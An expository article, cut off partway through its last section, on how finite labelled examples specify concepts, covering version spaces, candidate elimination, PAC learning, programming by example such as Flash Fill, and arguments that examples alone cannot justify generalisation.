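# Specifying concepts by labelled examples: how finite samples pick out concepts from infinite classes, and where they fail

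## Concepts, labelled examples and what it means to specify a concept

Concept learning means working out a general category from particular cases. A learner sees a finite number of items, each labelled "in" or "out", and then has to classify unlabelled items. People learn "bird" and "car" this way, and a spam filter learns "spam" from messages someone has already sorted. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), an early mathematical treatment of the subject, treats learning in general as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming.

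Examples are most useful where a definition is hard to write. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who wants a program to extract certain information from web documents. The person knows exactly what counts and can point to good examples, but may be unable to write the rule in a form that a machine could run. However, a finite set of examples usually fits many rules, and those rules give different labels to cases outside the set.

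### The basic terms

Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses the example of days on which his friend Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast take two values each, so there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible days. Those 96 days are the *domain*, the set of all things that might need to be classified.

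A *concept* is a subset of the domain or, equivalently, a rule that assigns yes or no to every member. If the domain is animals, the concept "bird" is the set of all birds, or the rule that assigns yes to birds and no to all other animals. Unlike in ordinary usage, two descriptions that sort every member of the domain the same way count as one concept, even if they sound different.

A *labelled example* is one member of the domain together with its correct classification. A sunny, warm day with normal humidity, a strong wind, warm water and a steady forecast, labelled "yes, Aldo enjoyed it", is a *positive* example. A day labelled "no" is a *negative* example. A *sample* is a finite set of labelled examples. Aldo's sample has three positive days and one negative day, which was rainy, cold and humid.

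The *target concept* is the concept the examples are meant to convey, in this case the full set of days that Aldo would enjoy. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses an example from poker, where the domain is all ordered pairs of poker hands and the target is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a negative example. Anyone who has learned poker by watching which hands win has learned from a sample of this kind.

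The *hypothesis class* is the set of concepts that the learner is able or willing to consider. It can be far smaller than the set of all concepts. Aldo's 96 days have 2⁹⁶ subsets, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The learner in Mitchell's chapter considers only rules that, for each attribute, either require one particular value or allow any. This gives four options for the sky and three for each of the other five attributes, so there are 4 × 3⁵ = 972 rules, and the concept with no days in it brings the total to 973. None of them is "sunny or cloudy", so if that is what Aldo likes, this learner can't learn it from any number of examples.

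A concept is *consistent* with a sample if it agrees with every label, including the negative ones. "Sunny days" and "warm days" both get all four of Aldo's days right, while "cold, humid days" gets all four wrong. Of the 973 rules, six are consistent with the four days, and these six form the *version space*.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one consistent concept over another. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, though they use "bias" more broadly. Bias is not a fault in a learner, and someone who concludes from the four days that Aldo likes sun, and that the warmth was incidental, may well be right. But the preference for sun over warmth did not come from the four days, because the two rules fit them equally well.

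### A world of eight objects

A small domain might contain eight objects, one for each combination of size (large or small), colour (red or blue) and shape (round or square). A concept over this domain assigns yes or no to each object, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts. Some have short names, such as "red" or "small and square". Most don't, but they are still concepts. For example, one concept includes only the large red round object and the small blue square one.

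Now take this sample of two examples:

- large red round: yes
- large blue round: no

Two of the eight answers are now fixed. The other six are free, so 2⁶ = 64 of the 256 concepts are consistent with the sample. Here are three of them.

| Object | Label in the sample | "Red" | "Only the large red round one" | "All but the large blue round one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large red round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
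| large blue round | no | no | no | no |
| large red square | none | yes | no | yes |
| large blue square | none | no | no | yes |
| small red round | none | yes | no | yes |
| small blue round | none | no | no | yes |
| small red square | none | yes | no | yes |
| small blue square | none | no | no | yes |

Most people who saw the two examples would presumably guess "red", because the two objects differ only in colour and "red" is a word we already have. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is part of the sample, which contains only two objects and their labels. The last two columns of the table disagree on all six unlabelled objects.

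### What "infinite" can mean

A case with eight objects is finite in every respect, but people who wonder how a few examples can fix a concept are often thinking of something infinite. They are not always thinking of the same infinite thing, and the difficulty depends a good deal on which one they mean.

Having infinitely many members, as "even number" does, does not by itself make a concept hard to specify by examples. If the learner already knows that the target is either the even whole numbers or the odd ones, there are only two candidates, and a single labelled number determines which is correct and how to label every other whole number.

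Picking out one concept is harder when the class is infinite. Suppose water is warm enough to swim in at or above some cut-off temperature, which could lie anywhere on the scale. Each possible cut-off defines a separate concept. However many temperatures a swimmer tries, there is a gap between the warmest one labelled "too cold" and the coolest one labelled "warm enough", and every cut-off inside that gap is consistent with the sample. Trying more temperatures can narrow the gap, but any finite sample leaves infinitely many possible cut-offs in it.

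People also speak loosely of infinity when one small sample teaches a very large number of categories at once, though the number is finite and only grows very fast. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues showed people four drawings of alien creatures along with eight made-up words, each of which applied to some or, in one case, all of the drawings. Each word stood for a yes-or-no feature, such as having a round body. In theory, k well-chosen drawings can teach 2ᵏ⁻¹ such features, so four drawings can teach eight, which combine to give 2⁸ = 256 kinds of creature. (The 256 in the world of eight objects was the number of ways to sort those objects.) A learner who made no mistakes could tell all 256 kinds apart, but the participants did much less well. On average they worked out the meaning of about 65% of the words, and they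 labelled a new creature correctly on all eight features about 40% of the time.

### Exactly right, or right nearly always

Suppose the target in the eight-object world is "red, except for the small red square", and the learner chooses "red". Whether it has learned the target concept depends on what we count as learning.

*Exact identification* requires the learner to name the target itself. In Angluin's version, the learner must eventually stop and give a single answer, and that answer must match the target on every member of the domain, which "red" does not do.

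The other standard, *probably approximately correct* identification, goes back to Valiant. It also requires a probability distribution over the domain, which governs how often each object comes up. The error of a guess is the total probability of the objects on which the guess and the target disagree. The learner must keep this error below a small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small and allows for an unlucky sample. If small red square objects make up one case in a hundred, the guess "red" has an error of 0.01, which is acceptable if ε is larger than 0.01.

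Angluin gives an example in which exact identification is much harder than prediction. A lock opens to one binary code of length 20, and the target concept contains only that code. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, so a learner that tests them one at a time may need 1,048,575 tests to be certain of the answer. To predict well, the learner can draw labelled codes at random from whatever distribution is in force. If the right code turns up, the learner names it. Otherwise, it names any code that has not appeared. After enough draws, every code with a probability above ε/2 will very likely have appeared. In that case, if the right code has not appeared, it and the learner's guess each have a probability of at most ε/2. The guess and the target disagree only on those two codes, so they disagree at most a fraction ε of the time. Angluin shows that the number of draws need grow only in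 proportion to the length of the code, while the number of tests for exact identification doubles with every added digit.

The learner meets the weaker standard even though it cannot open the lock. That seems right if its task was to label codes as they come, but absurd if its task was to open the door. The weaker standard also ties success to a distribution. A learner with a low error on cases that arise in one way may not have a low error on cases selected in another, and a person who tested this one only on small red squares would find it wrong every time.

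### Where the examples come from

Valiant calls the way a learner gets its information the *learning protocol*. The choice of protocol can change the number of examples needed by orders of magnitude.

Zhu and colleagues compare three arrangements on one task, the swimmer's problem restated for the numbers from 0 to 1. The target concept is "at or above some cut-off", every label is correct, and the learner should locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

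With *random draws*, neighbouring points are typically about 1/n apart after n examples. The cut-off could lie anywhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples.

With *its own questions*, the learner picks a number and asks for the label. Its best choice is the middle of the range that is still open, because either answer rules out half. Ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, so about 10 examples are enough. Mitchell's chapter compares this to twenty questions, where a good question splits the remaining candidates evenly.

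A *helpful teacher* who already knows the cut-off needs only two examples: a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above it, no more than 0.001 apart. Two examples are enough for any prediction tolerance above zero, because the teacher can move the points closer together. However, some gap always remains, so no finite number of examples identifies this target exactly.

A teacher who knows a concept may still need examples to convey it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who wants students to tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She knows the right boundaries but cannot transfer them directly into the students' minds, so she chooses rock samples that will lead the students to them.

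Well-chosen examples can rule out concepts that random ones leave open. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), a computer program learned to teach concepts about coloured shapes, such as "red", by showing pairs of images that belong to them. Two red images drawn at random might both have a border, and then "red with a border" fits as well as "red". The program chose images with only the relevant property in common in 87% of cases, compared with 36% for random pairs. The sample from the eight-object world also looks like a teacher's work, because its two objects differ only in colour. A random sample could have been "large red round: yes" and "large red square: yes", which fits "large" as well as "red".

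Each arrangement requires something that may be unavailable. A helpful teacher has to know the target. A learner that asks its own questions needs someone who can answer them and a way to construct useful cases to ask about. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a program would have to fabricate a realistic image showing only the features it is testing. Random draws need neither a helpful teacher nor constructed cases, but they use many labels, which take money and time to collect. Yinglun Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that the ImageNet collection of about 15 million labelled pictures took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years.

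### What a sample leaves open

All of these arrangements depend on an assumption about the target concept. The ten questions and the teacher's two points work because the learner assumes that the target is a cut-off. Without that assumption, the learner could not infer anything about 0.8 from a "no" at 0.29 and a "yes" at 0.31.

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* makes such assumptions explicit. It defines a learner's inductive bias as the smallest set of premises that must be added to the sample and the description of a new case for the learner's classification to follow logically. In the eight-object world, the two examples alone imply nothing about the label of the small red square object. If we add the premise that the target is one of "large", "small", "red", "blue", "round" and "square", only "red" is consistent with both examples, and the labels of all six remaining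 objects follow logically.

The learner's conclusions are guaranteed only if the premise is true. If the target was "large and red", the same two examples were correct and the deduction was valid, but the learner is wrong about both small red objects. What must a learner assume beyond the sample to conclude anything about an unseen case, and what could justify that assumption over another?

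## How examples rule out candidate concepts

If a learner assumes that its target belongs to a limited class, each label lets it discard the concepts in the class that contradict it. Suppose the learner in the eight-object world considers only *conjunctions*, which either require one value of each attribute or allow any, like the rules for Aldo's days. Size, colour and shape have three options each, so there are 3³ = 27 conjunctions, and the concept containing no objects brings the total to 28. The class includes "red" and "small and square", but not "red or round".

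The sample was "large red round: yes" and "large blue round: no". The first label rules out the empty concept and every conjunction that requires small, blue or square, which leaves eight concepts. Four of these allow any colour, so they include the large blue round object, and the second label rules them out. The remaining four all require red.

| Unlabelled object | "Red" | "Large and red" | "Red and round" | "Large, red and round" |
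|---|---|---|---|---|
| large red square | yes | yes | no | no |
| small red round | yes | no | yes | no |
| small red square | yes | no | no | no |
| large blue square | no | no | no | no |
| small blue round | no | no | no | no |
| small blue square | no | no | no | no |

The examples don't determine which of the four concepts is the target, but the learner can still label the three unseen blue objects, because all four concepts exclude them. It can't determine the label of any unseen red object. Without the restriction to conjunctions, it couldn't determine the labels of the blue ones either.

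### Two boundaries instead of a list

A learner with 28 candidates can list them all and cross out the ones that disagree with each new label. If there are billions of candidates, or infinitely many, it needs a shorter way to record which ones remain. Mitchell's *candidate-elimination algorithm*, introduced in 1977, shortens the record by using the fact that some concepts contain others.

One concept is *more general* than another if it includes everything in the other and something else. "Red" is more general than "red and round", which is more general than "large, red and round". Some pairs of concepts can't be ordered this way. "Red" and "round" overlap, but neither contains the other. "Every object" is the most general concept, and the empty concept is the most specific.

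The algorithm stores only the two boundaries of the version space. The *specific boundary*, S, contains every consistent concept that can't be made more specific without becoming inconsistent with the examples. The *general boundary*, G, contains every consistent concept that can't be made more general without becoming inconsistent. For the two coloured objects, S is "large, red and round" and G is "red".

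Any concept in the class that lies between the boundaries is also consistent. It contains a member of S, so it includes all the positive examples, and it lies inside a member of G, so it includes none of the negative ones. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* states the converse as a theorem, that every consistent concept lies between a member of S and a member of G as long as both boundaries are well defined.

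S starts with only the empty concept and G with only the concept "every object", so the whole class lies between them. Each label then changes S or G.

- A positive example moves S upwards. If a concept in S leaves the example out, the algorithm replaces it with the smallest enlargements that include the example and still lie inside a member of G. If a concept in G leaves the example out, the algorithm deletes it, because anything larger would take in an earlier negative example.
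- A negative example moves G downwards. If a concept in G includes the example, the algorithm replaces it with the largest reductions that exclude the example and still contain a member of S. If a concept in S includes the example, the algorithm deletes it.

In the eight-object world, the large red round object is a positive example, so S changes from the empty concept to "large, red and round", the smallest conjunction that includes it. The large blue round object is a negative example, so G must narrow from "every object" to exclude it. The three concepts that narrow G just enough are "small", "red" and "square", but "small" and "square" also exclude the positive example, so G becomes "red".

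### Four days of Aldo's sport

The same procedure takes Aldo's class of 973 concepts down to six.

| Day and label | S | G | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any day | no days | every day | 973 |
| 1. Sunny, warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast: yes | exactly that kind of day | every day | 64 |
| 2. The same, but with high humidity: yes | sunny, warm air, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | every day | 32 |
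| 3. Rainy, cold air, high humidity, strong wind, warm water, changing forecast: no | no change | "sunny"; "warm air"; "steady forecast" | 28 |
| 4. Sunny, warm air, high humidity, strong wind, cool water, changing forecast: yes | sunny, warm air, strong wind | "sunny"; "warm air" | 6 |

There are seven ways to narrow "every day" just enough to exclude the third day: require a sunny sky, a cloudy sky, warm air, normal humidity, a light wind, cool water or a steady forecast. Four of these are ruled out because they would also exclude a day that Aldo enjoyed. Requiring normal humidity, for example, would exclude the second day, which was humid. The fourth day also rules out requiring a steady forecast, since Aldo enjoyed that day even though the forecast was changing.

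Some labels eliminate many more concepts than others. The third day's label removes only 4 of the 32 remaining concepts, while the fourth day's removes 22 of 28. The order of the days affects the intermediate boundaries but not the final six concepts.

The learner can label a new day without checking all six concepts. If the day belongs to every concept in S, all six include it. If it belongs to no concept in G, all six exclude it. Eight of the 96 possible days are sunny and warm with a strong wind, so their label is yes. Another 32 are neither sunny nor warm, so their label is no. The four labelled examples therefore determine the labels of 40 days, 36 of which the learner had never seen.

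The six concepts disagree about the other 56 days. For example, only two of them include a sunny, cold day with a strong wind. Mitchell's chapter suggests that a learner could go with the majority and report how close the count was. If all six concepts were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Aldo would enjoy that day is one third.

A learner can label more days if it makes stronger assumptions. One that only memorised its examples could label four days without assuming anything. Candidate elimination assumes that the target is a conjunction, and it labels 40 days if it answers only when all the consistent concepts agree. Find-S, a simpler algorithm in the same chapter, keeps only the most specific consistent concept and uses it to label all 96 days. It labels the 56 days that candidate elimination leaves open as negative, which requires the further assumption that a day is negative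 unless the examples force it to be positive.

### Infinitely many candidates

The boundaries can also describe a version space that contains infinitely many concepts. Suppose a plant thrives within some interval of temperatures, and the learner considers every interval on the real line. The plant did well at 18 and 24 degrees and badly at 10 and 32. The smallest consistent interval runs from 18 to 24 and includes both ends. The largest runs from 10 to 32 and excludes both ends. Every other consistent interval has a lower end from 10 to 18 and an upper end from 24 to 32, so these four temperatures are enough to describe the whole version space.

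The same two rules move the boundaries. If the plant also does well at 27 degrees, the smallest interval grows to 18–27. If it then does badly at 12, the lower end of the largest interval moves up from 10 to 12. At any stage the learner can say yes to a temperature inside the smallest interval and no to one outside the largest.

This works only because the class contains intervals with and without their end points. In an exercise in Mitchell's chapter, every interval excludes its end points. Any such interval that includes 18 and 24 can shrink a little and still include both, so none is the most specific. If every interval had to include its end points, no interval would be the most general, because one that stops short of 10 could always extend a little closer to it.

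In a class that big, we have to check that the boundaries exist. Gunter, Ngair and colleagues (1991) found several conditions under which finite sets of concepts can represent a language's version spaces, even when the language can express infinitely many concepts. Haym Hirsh showed that a version space can be represented by its boundaries exactly when it contains every concept in the class that lies between two of its members, and each member lies between a most specific one and a most general one.

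### Programs as candidates

Researchers have since used version spaces to learn computer programs from examples. Lau, Domingos and Weld (2000), in *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, wanted a text editor that could take over a repetitive task after its user had performed it once or twice. In their setting, a candidate is a function from inputs to outputs, and an example is an input paired with its correct output. A concept is the special case of a function whose only outputs are yes and no.

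*Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) describes a user who moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6. The user may have meant "go to the next line" or "go to the beginning of line 6". The editor handles rows and columns separately. The move fits both "go to row 6" and "go down one row" for the row, and both "go to column 1" and "stay in this column" for the column. Any row option can go with any column option, so 2 + 2 stored entries represent 2 × 2 = 4 programs. If the user later moves from line 9 to line 10, that move rules out "go to row 6".

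The saving in storage grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten independent parts with two options each give 1,024 programs but need only 20 stored entries. *Version space algebra* builds a large version space out of small ones in this way. A *union* pools alternatives, such as absolute and relative row movements, and a *join* pairs them up, such as a row movement with a column movement. Storage grows with the sum of the options instead of their product only if the parts are independent, meaning that any consistent row movement paired with any consistent column movement gives a consistent pair.

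Lau and colleagues tested their editor, SMARTedit, on six tasks with three users. In every case, the editor needed only one or two demonstrations to do the rest of the task correctly. Each task had only four to eight repetitions, so the editor never had to complete more than six cases itself. The result is good evidence that the editor can save people some repetitive work, but weaker evidence that it had found the one program that would have worked on every file.

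Spreadsheet users may not care how candidate programs differ on text outside their spreadsheets. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a user who asked an online help forum how to extract phone numbers from messy text. The expert's third attempt, which satisfied the user, looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. A program that required digits would have given the same outputs on that spreadsheet, and one that required the area code 865 might have too. These programs differ over the domain of all possible text, but this user's domain was one column of cells.

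Gulwani built a system to take the expert's place, and it has to keep track of a huge number of programs. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) show why with one phone number in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*. The user wants "(425)-706-7709" to become "425-706-7709". A program could copy "425" and then "-706-7709", or it could copy the three groups of digits separately and print its own hyphens between them. Both programs fit the example, but the user also has a number written "510.220.5586", which has no hyphens for the first program to copy.

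Their solution is to store, for each piece of the output, the expressions that could produce it. A string of 12 characters has 13 positions where a piece could begin or end, so it has only 78 possible pieces, though there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to cut the whole string into consecutive pieces. With just two expressions per piece, 156 stored expressions would represent 2 × 3¹¹ = 354,294 programs. A piece often has many more than two. For example, a program could get "706" from "425-706-7709" by taking the second number, the second-last run of letters and digits, or whatever lies between the first hyphen and the last.

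Given a second example, the system keeps only the programs that fit both examples. If no program fits both, it can put the examples in separate branches of a conditional, which is how it learns to add the area code "425" only where the code is missing. A program with a separate branch for every example could fit almost any sample, so the system merges branches wherever it can. It also ranks the surviving programs to decide which one to run.

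Gulwani reports that the 2011 version took less than a tenth of a second per round on average and typically needed one to four rounds of examples. The speed depends on a restricted language for describing text. Patterns in this language cannot contain "or", for instance. If they could, the system would lose its efficient way of listing the patterns that fit. A language that can express more programs also requires more examples to pick out the right one, as *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* points out.

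Microsoft put the method into Excel 2013 as Flash Fill, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2015) call the first mass-market product of its kind. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, still describes version space algebra as the core of systems like Flash Fill. Much of the work since Flash Fill has addressed the ambiguity that remains after the user gives examples. Singh (2016) narrows the candidates by looking for patterns that the user's unlabelled rows share.

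Other program synthesisers eliminate candidates without storing all the consistent ones. The algorithm in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) proposes one program at a time and checks it against a specification. If the program fails, the algorithm finds an input on which it fails and uses that input to rule out more candidates. If no candidates remain, the algorithm reports that there is no solution.

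### When consistent concepts are hard to find

Even for conjunctions, the general boundary G can grow exponentially with the number of examples when there are many attributes, although the specific boundary S never holds more than one concept. *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) avoids this growth by keeping S but replacing G with a list of the negative examples. In the eight-object world, a learner using this method can check whether any consistent conjunction includes the small blue round object by finding the smallest conjunction that includes both it and the large red round one. That conjunction is "round", which also includes the large blue round object on the negative list, so no consistent conjunction includes the small blue round object.

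A learner can classify a new case without either boundary. It adds the case to its sample with the label "yes" and checks whether any concept in the class still fits, then does the same with "no". If only one label leaves a concept that fits, that label is the answer. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) shows that learning with version spaces is equivalent to this *consistency problem* of deciding whether any concept in the class fits a sample. This makes version spaces usable for classes whose boundaries are infinite or don't exist, as long as the learner can solve the consistency problem for them.

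Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, proved that deciding whether any concept in a class fits a sample can be *NP-complete*. Every known method for NP-complete problems can take time that grows faster than any power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. Haussler considered scenes that contain several objects, and concepts such as "arch", which includes any scene with two upright blocks, set apart, that support a third. A concept of this type requires that the scene contain objects with certain properties and relations, without specifying which object is which. The result holds even if every scene has just two objects, every attribute is yes or no, and there are no relations.

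Haussler's proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a sample of scenes. The puzzle has statements that may be true or false and a list of demands such as "A is true or B is false". The solver must find out whether all the demands can be met at once. For each statement, such as A, Haussler gives the objects two attributes, which we can call "A" and "not-A".

He then adds a positive scene in which one object lacks only "A" and the other lacks only "not-A". A concept that requires a single object to have both attributes excludes this scene, so a consistent concept can require at most one of them. For each demand, he adds a negative scene in which both objects lack exactly the attributes the demand mentions. To exclude that scene, a concept must require at least one of those attributes. Two more positive scenes rule out concepts of other forms. Any concept that fits the whole sample is therefore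 a solution to the puzzle, and if no concept fits, the puzzle has no solution.

When each scene contains a single object, the learner knows which object the rule is about and can quickly find a consistent conjunction using only the specific boundary. When there are two objects, the learner doesn't know which one made a positive scene positive, and the possible combinations multiply as positive scenes are added. Haussler describes samples of 2n + 2 scenes with 2ⁿ consistent concepts. None of these concepts is more general than another, so all of them belong to both boundaries. With n = 30, there are 62 scenes and more than a billion concepts in each boundary.

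This is a worst case, and Haussler notes that several rule-of-thumb methods seem to work well in applications. He shows that the obstacle is computation, not a shortage of examples.

Grammars cause a different problem. A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules that each rewrite a single symbol as a string of symbols. The rules S → b and S → aS, for example, generate b, ab, aab and so on. The domain is all strings, and the examples are strings that the grammar should or should not generate. VanLehn and Ball (1987) took up the problem in *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-Free Grammars* because they were studying how people learn arithmetic procedures from worked examples, and some psychological theories represent those procedures in a form equivalent to such grammars.

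If any context-free grammar is consistent with a sample, infinitely many are. The boundaries of this set, its most general and most specific grammars, are also infinite. No algorithm can decide in every case whether one grammar is more general than another, so a learner can't reliably order the candidates by generality.

Agreement among the grammars that fit the sample also cannot determine the label of any other string. One of these grammars generates only the positive strings in the sample and another generates every string except the negative ones, so they disagree about every unlabelled string.

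VanLehn and Ball respond by considering only *reduced* grammars, in which removing any of the rules would make the grammar inconsistent with the examples. Suppose that ab and aab are positive and that a and ba are negative. The two-rule grammar above is reduced, since it needs both rules to generate the positive strings. If we add the rule S → bb, the grammar still fits the examples but is no longer reduced, because it would fit without that rule.

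They prove that only finitely many reduced grammars fit any given sample. To compute with these grammars, they replace the relation "more general" with a similar one that a program can check. The resulting set is slightly larger but still finite. In 1987 their program took a few hours to process a small sample. The restriction to reduced grammars is plausible for human learners, who presumably don't acquire rules that none of their examples called for, but it is still an assumption about the target grammar.

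### Wrong labels

Candidate elimination never restores a discarded concept, so it depends on every label being correct. Suppose someone mistakenly labels Aldo's second day negative. That day differed from the first only in its humidity, so the general boundary shrinks to "normal humidity". The third day was humid and negative, which is consistent with that boundary. The fourth was humid and positive, so the algorithm deletes "normal humidity". No concepts are left, because any conjunction that includes the first and fourth days also includes the second.

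Here the learner can find out that something is wrong, though not which label is at fault, and it may find out much later or never. If the target in the eight-object world is "red" and someone labels the large blue round object "yes", four conjunctions still fit: "large", "round", "large and round" and "every object". The wrong label has ruled out the true target, but nothing in the two labels reveals the error.

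Lau and colleagues give this weakness and the size of the boundaries as the two main reasons why version spaces have had few practical uses. There are partial remedies, but each depends on an assumption about how many errors there are or what they look like. An early extension by Mitchell tolerates a fixed number of wrong labels. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, builds a separate version space for each piece of information and intersects them, so the set for a doubtful example can include concepts that narrowly miss it. Gulwani says his spreadsheet system can identify a user's likely mistake if it is small and the other examples are correct.

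### A target that the language cannot express

Correct labels can also leave a learner with no candidates. Suppose Aldo likes sunny or cloudy days, and the learner considers only conjunctions. It sees three days that differ only in the sky, with the sunny and cloudy days labelled yes and the rainy day labelled no. Any conjunction that includes both the sunny and cloudy days must allow any sky, so it also includes the rainy day. No conjunction fits all three labels, and the learner can't tell whether one of them is wrong.

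Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, assume that the labels are right and take an empty version space as proof that the language for describing concepts is wrong. The learner should then extend the language, but it can usually do so in many ways, and each extension leads to different labels for unseen cases.

In an example from calculus, the target concept is the set of integrals that a certain sequence of steps can solve. The integrals of cos⁵ x and cos⁷ x are positive examples, and the integral of another power of cosine is a negative example. The learner's language has no term that covers both positives without also covering the negative. The learner could add the term "5 or 7". That fits the sample, but it excludes the integral of cos⁹ x, which the same steps would solve.

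The better extension comes from working out why the steps succeed. With cos⁷ x, the solver sets aside one factor of cosine, writes the rest as (cos² x)³ and replaces cos² x with 1 − sin² x. Substituting u for sin x then leaves (1 − u²)³, a polynomial that is easy to integrate. Working backwards from the polynomial, Utgoff and Mitchell find that the steps work only if the exponent c makes (c − 1)/2 a whole number, so c must be odd. "Odd integer" is a new term in the language, and it includes 9.

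Both "odd integer" and "5 or 7" fit the labelled examples, so choosing "odd integer" required knowledge of how the integrals are solved. Utgoff and Mitchell worked this case out by hand. They expected that automatic suggestions for new terms would often be wrong, so a learner would need a way to withdraw them. They also thought that this kind of analysis would usually be too difficult to replace learning from examples. A designer could avoid such repairs altogether by giving the learner a language that expresses every subset of the domain, so that no target would be missing from it.

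## Why examples settle nothing when every concept is allowed

In 1980 Mitchell argued that a learner whose language can express every subset of the domain can't say anything about unseen cases. His argument has three premises:

- The hypothesis class contains every subset of the domain.
- The learner uses nothing except consistency with the sample to choose among these concepts.
- The case it has to label is not in the sample.

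If we take any concept in the version space and change only whether it includes the new case, the result is still a subset of the domain, so it is in the class. It also still agrees with every label, because the sample doesn't contain the new case. Reversing the change recovers the original concept. The version space therefore consists of pairs that differ only on the new case, and exactly half of its concepts include that case.

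In the eight-object world, the labels "large red round: yes" and "large blue round: no" left 64 of the 256 concepts. Each of these can be paired with the concept that differs from it only on the small red square object. For example, "red" is paired with "red, except for the small red square". There are 32 such pairs, so 32 concepts include that object and 32 exclude it. The same is true of the other five unlabelled objects, so a majority vote among the remaining concepts is tied on all six.

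More labels shrink the version space, but the remaining concepts still split evenly on every unlabelled object. After seven labels only two concepts are left, and they disagree about the eighth object. When the learner considered only conjunctions, Aldo's four days determined the labels of 36 unseen days. If it considers all 2⁹⁶ concepts, the same four days leave 2⁹² candidates and determine none of the other 92 labels. As Mitchell points out in his textbook chapter, this learner must see every member of the domain before it can settle on one concept.

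A learner can admit all 256 concepts and still break the tie if it uses something besides consistency with the examples. For instance, a learner that prefers concepts with short names would choose "red" and label all eight objects.

### A function on nineteen numbers

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count for any number of labels. If a domain has n members, each with k possible labels, and the sample covers m members, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the sample. For any unseen member and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give the member that label. When k = 2, half the functions give each label, which is Mitchell's even split.

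In one example, the domain and the set of labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 maps to 8 and 11 maps to 11, and must predict what 0 maps to. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these examples, or about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 labels. The examples therefore give no reason to prefer 0, the answer most people would give.

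One rival to f(x) = x is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where we divide each result by 19 and keep the remainder. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits all three examples, but it maps 0 to 9.

One could object that the rival comes from a more flexible class. On these numbers there are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but only 19² = 361 straight lines, and a good fit from a small class is less likely to be a coincidence. The examples don't determine the value at 0 within the larger class, because nineteen of its polynomials fit them and each maps 0 to a different number.

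However, the rival belongs to a small class too. Ebtekar and colleagues fix the leading terms x³ − 4x² and let the other two coefficients vary, which gives another class of 361 functions. Exactly one straight line and exactly one of these cubics fit the three examples. A preference for small classes therefore doesn't favour either function.

We have good reason to suspect the odd class, because someone built it around the rival after seeing the examples. But Ebtekar and colleagues ask why it feels tailored to the examples when the class of straight lines does not. Without our preference for straight lines, the two cases are symmetrical. Low degree is not a safe general rule either, since rounding each number down to a multiple of 10 is a simple function that straight lines fit badly.

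Holding back some examples as a test doesn't help either. Suppose the learner picks functions at random from those that fit the other examples until it finds one that also fits the held-back ones. That function is still a random guess on all the remaining numbers.

### Learning a bias from earlier tasks

People usually defend a preference for simple functions by pointing out that it has worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this defence has the same problem. They treat each past task as a single example whose label is an entire function, and apply the same count.

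Suppose a learner in the eight-object world has already met fifty concepts, each a colour or a shape. If any sequence of concepts is possible, the sequences that begin with those fifty divide equally among the 256 candidates for the next concept. The first fifty all had short names, but that is no evidence that the next will have one unless the learner assumes that its tasks resemble each other.

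They make the same point about evolution with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function maps that number to itself. After days with 4, 8 and 11, the survivors are exactly the creatures whose functions fit those three examples. If every function was equally common in the original population, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will survive a fourth day with a new number. That is the same rate as on the first day, so selection has not made the survivors any better at new numbers.

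Real organisms do learn. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the starting population was never uniform, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones. They propose a starting bias based on Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs. The corollary allows experience to refine a bias, but the first bias has to come from something other than experience.

### How many concepts a sample can convey

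We can count the answers a learner can give instead of the candidates that remain. A learner that follows a fixed rule gives one answer for each labelled sample. Two given objects can be labelled in only four ways, so a learner that sees their labels can identify at most 4 of the 256 concepts exactly. With m given objects, the limit is 2ᵐ concepts.

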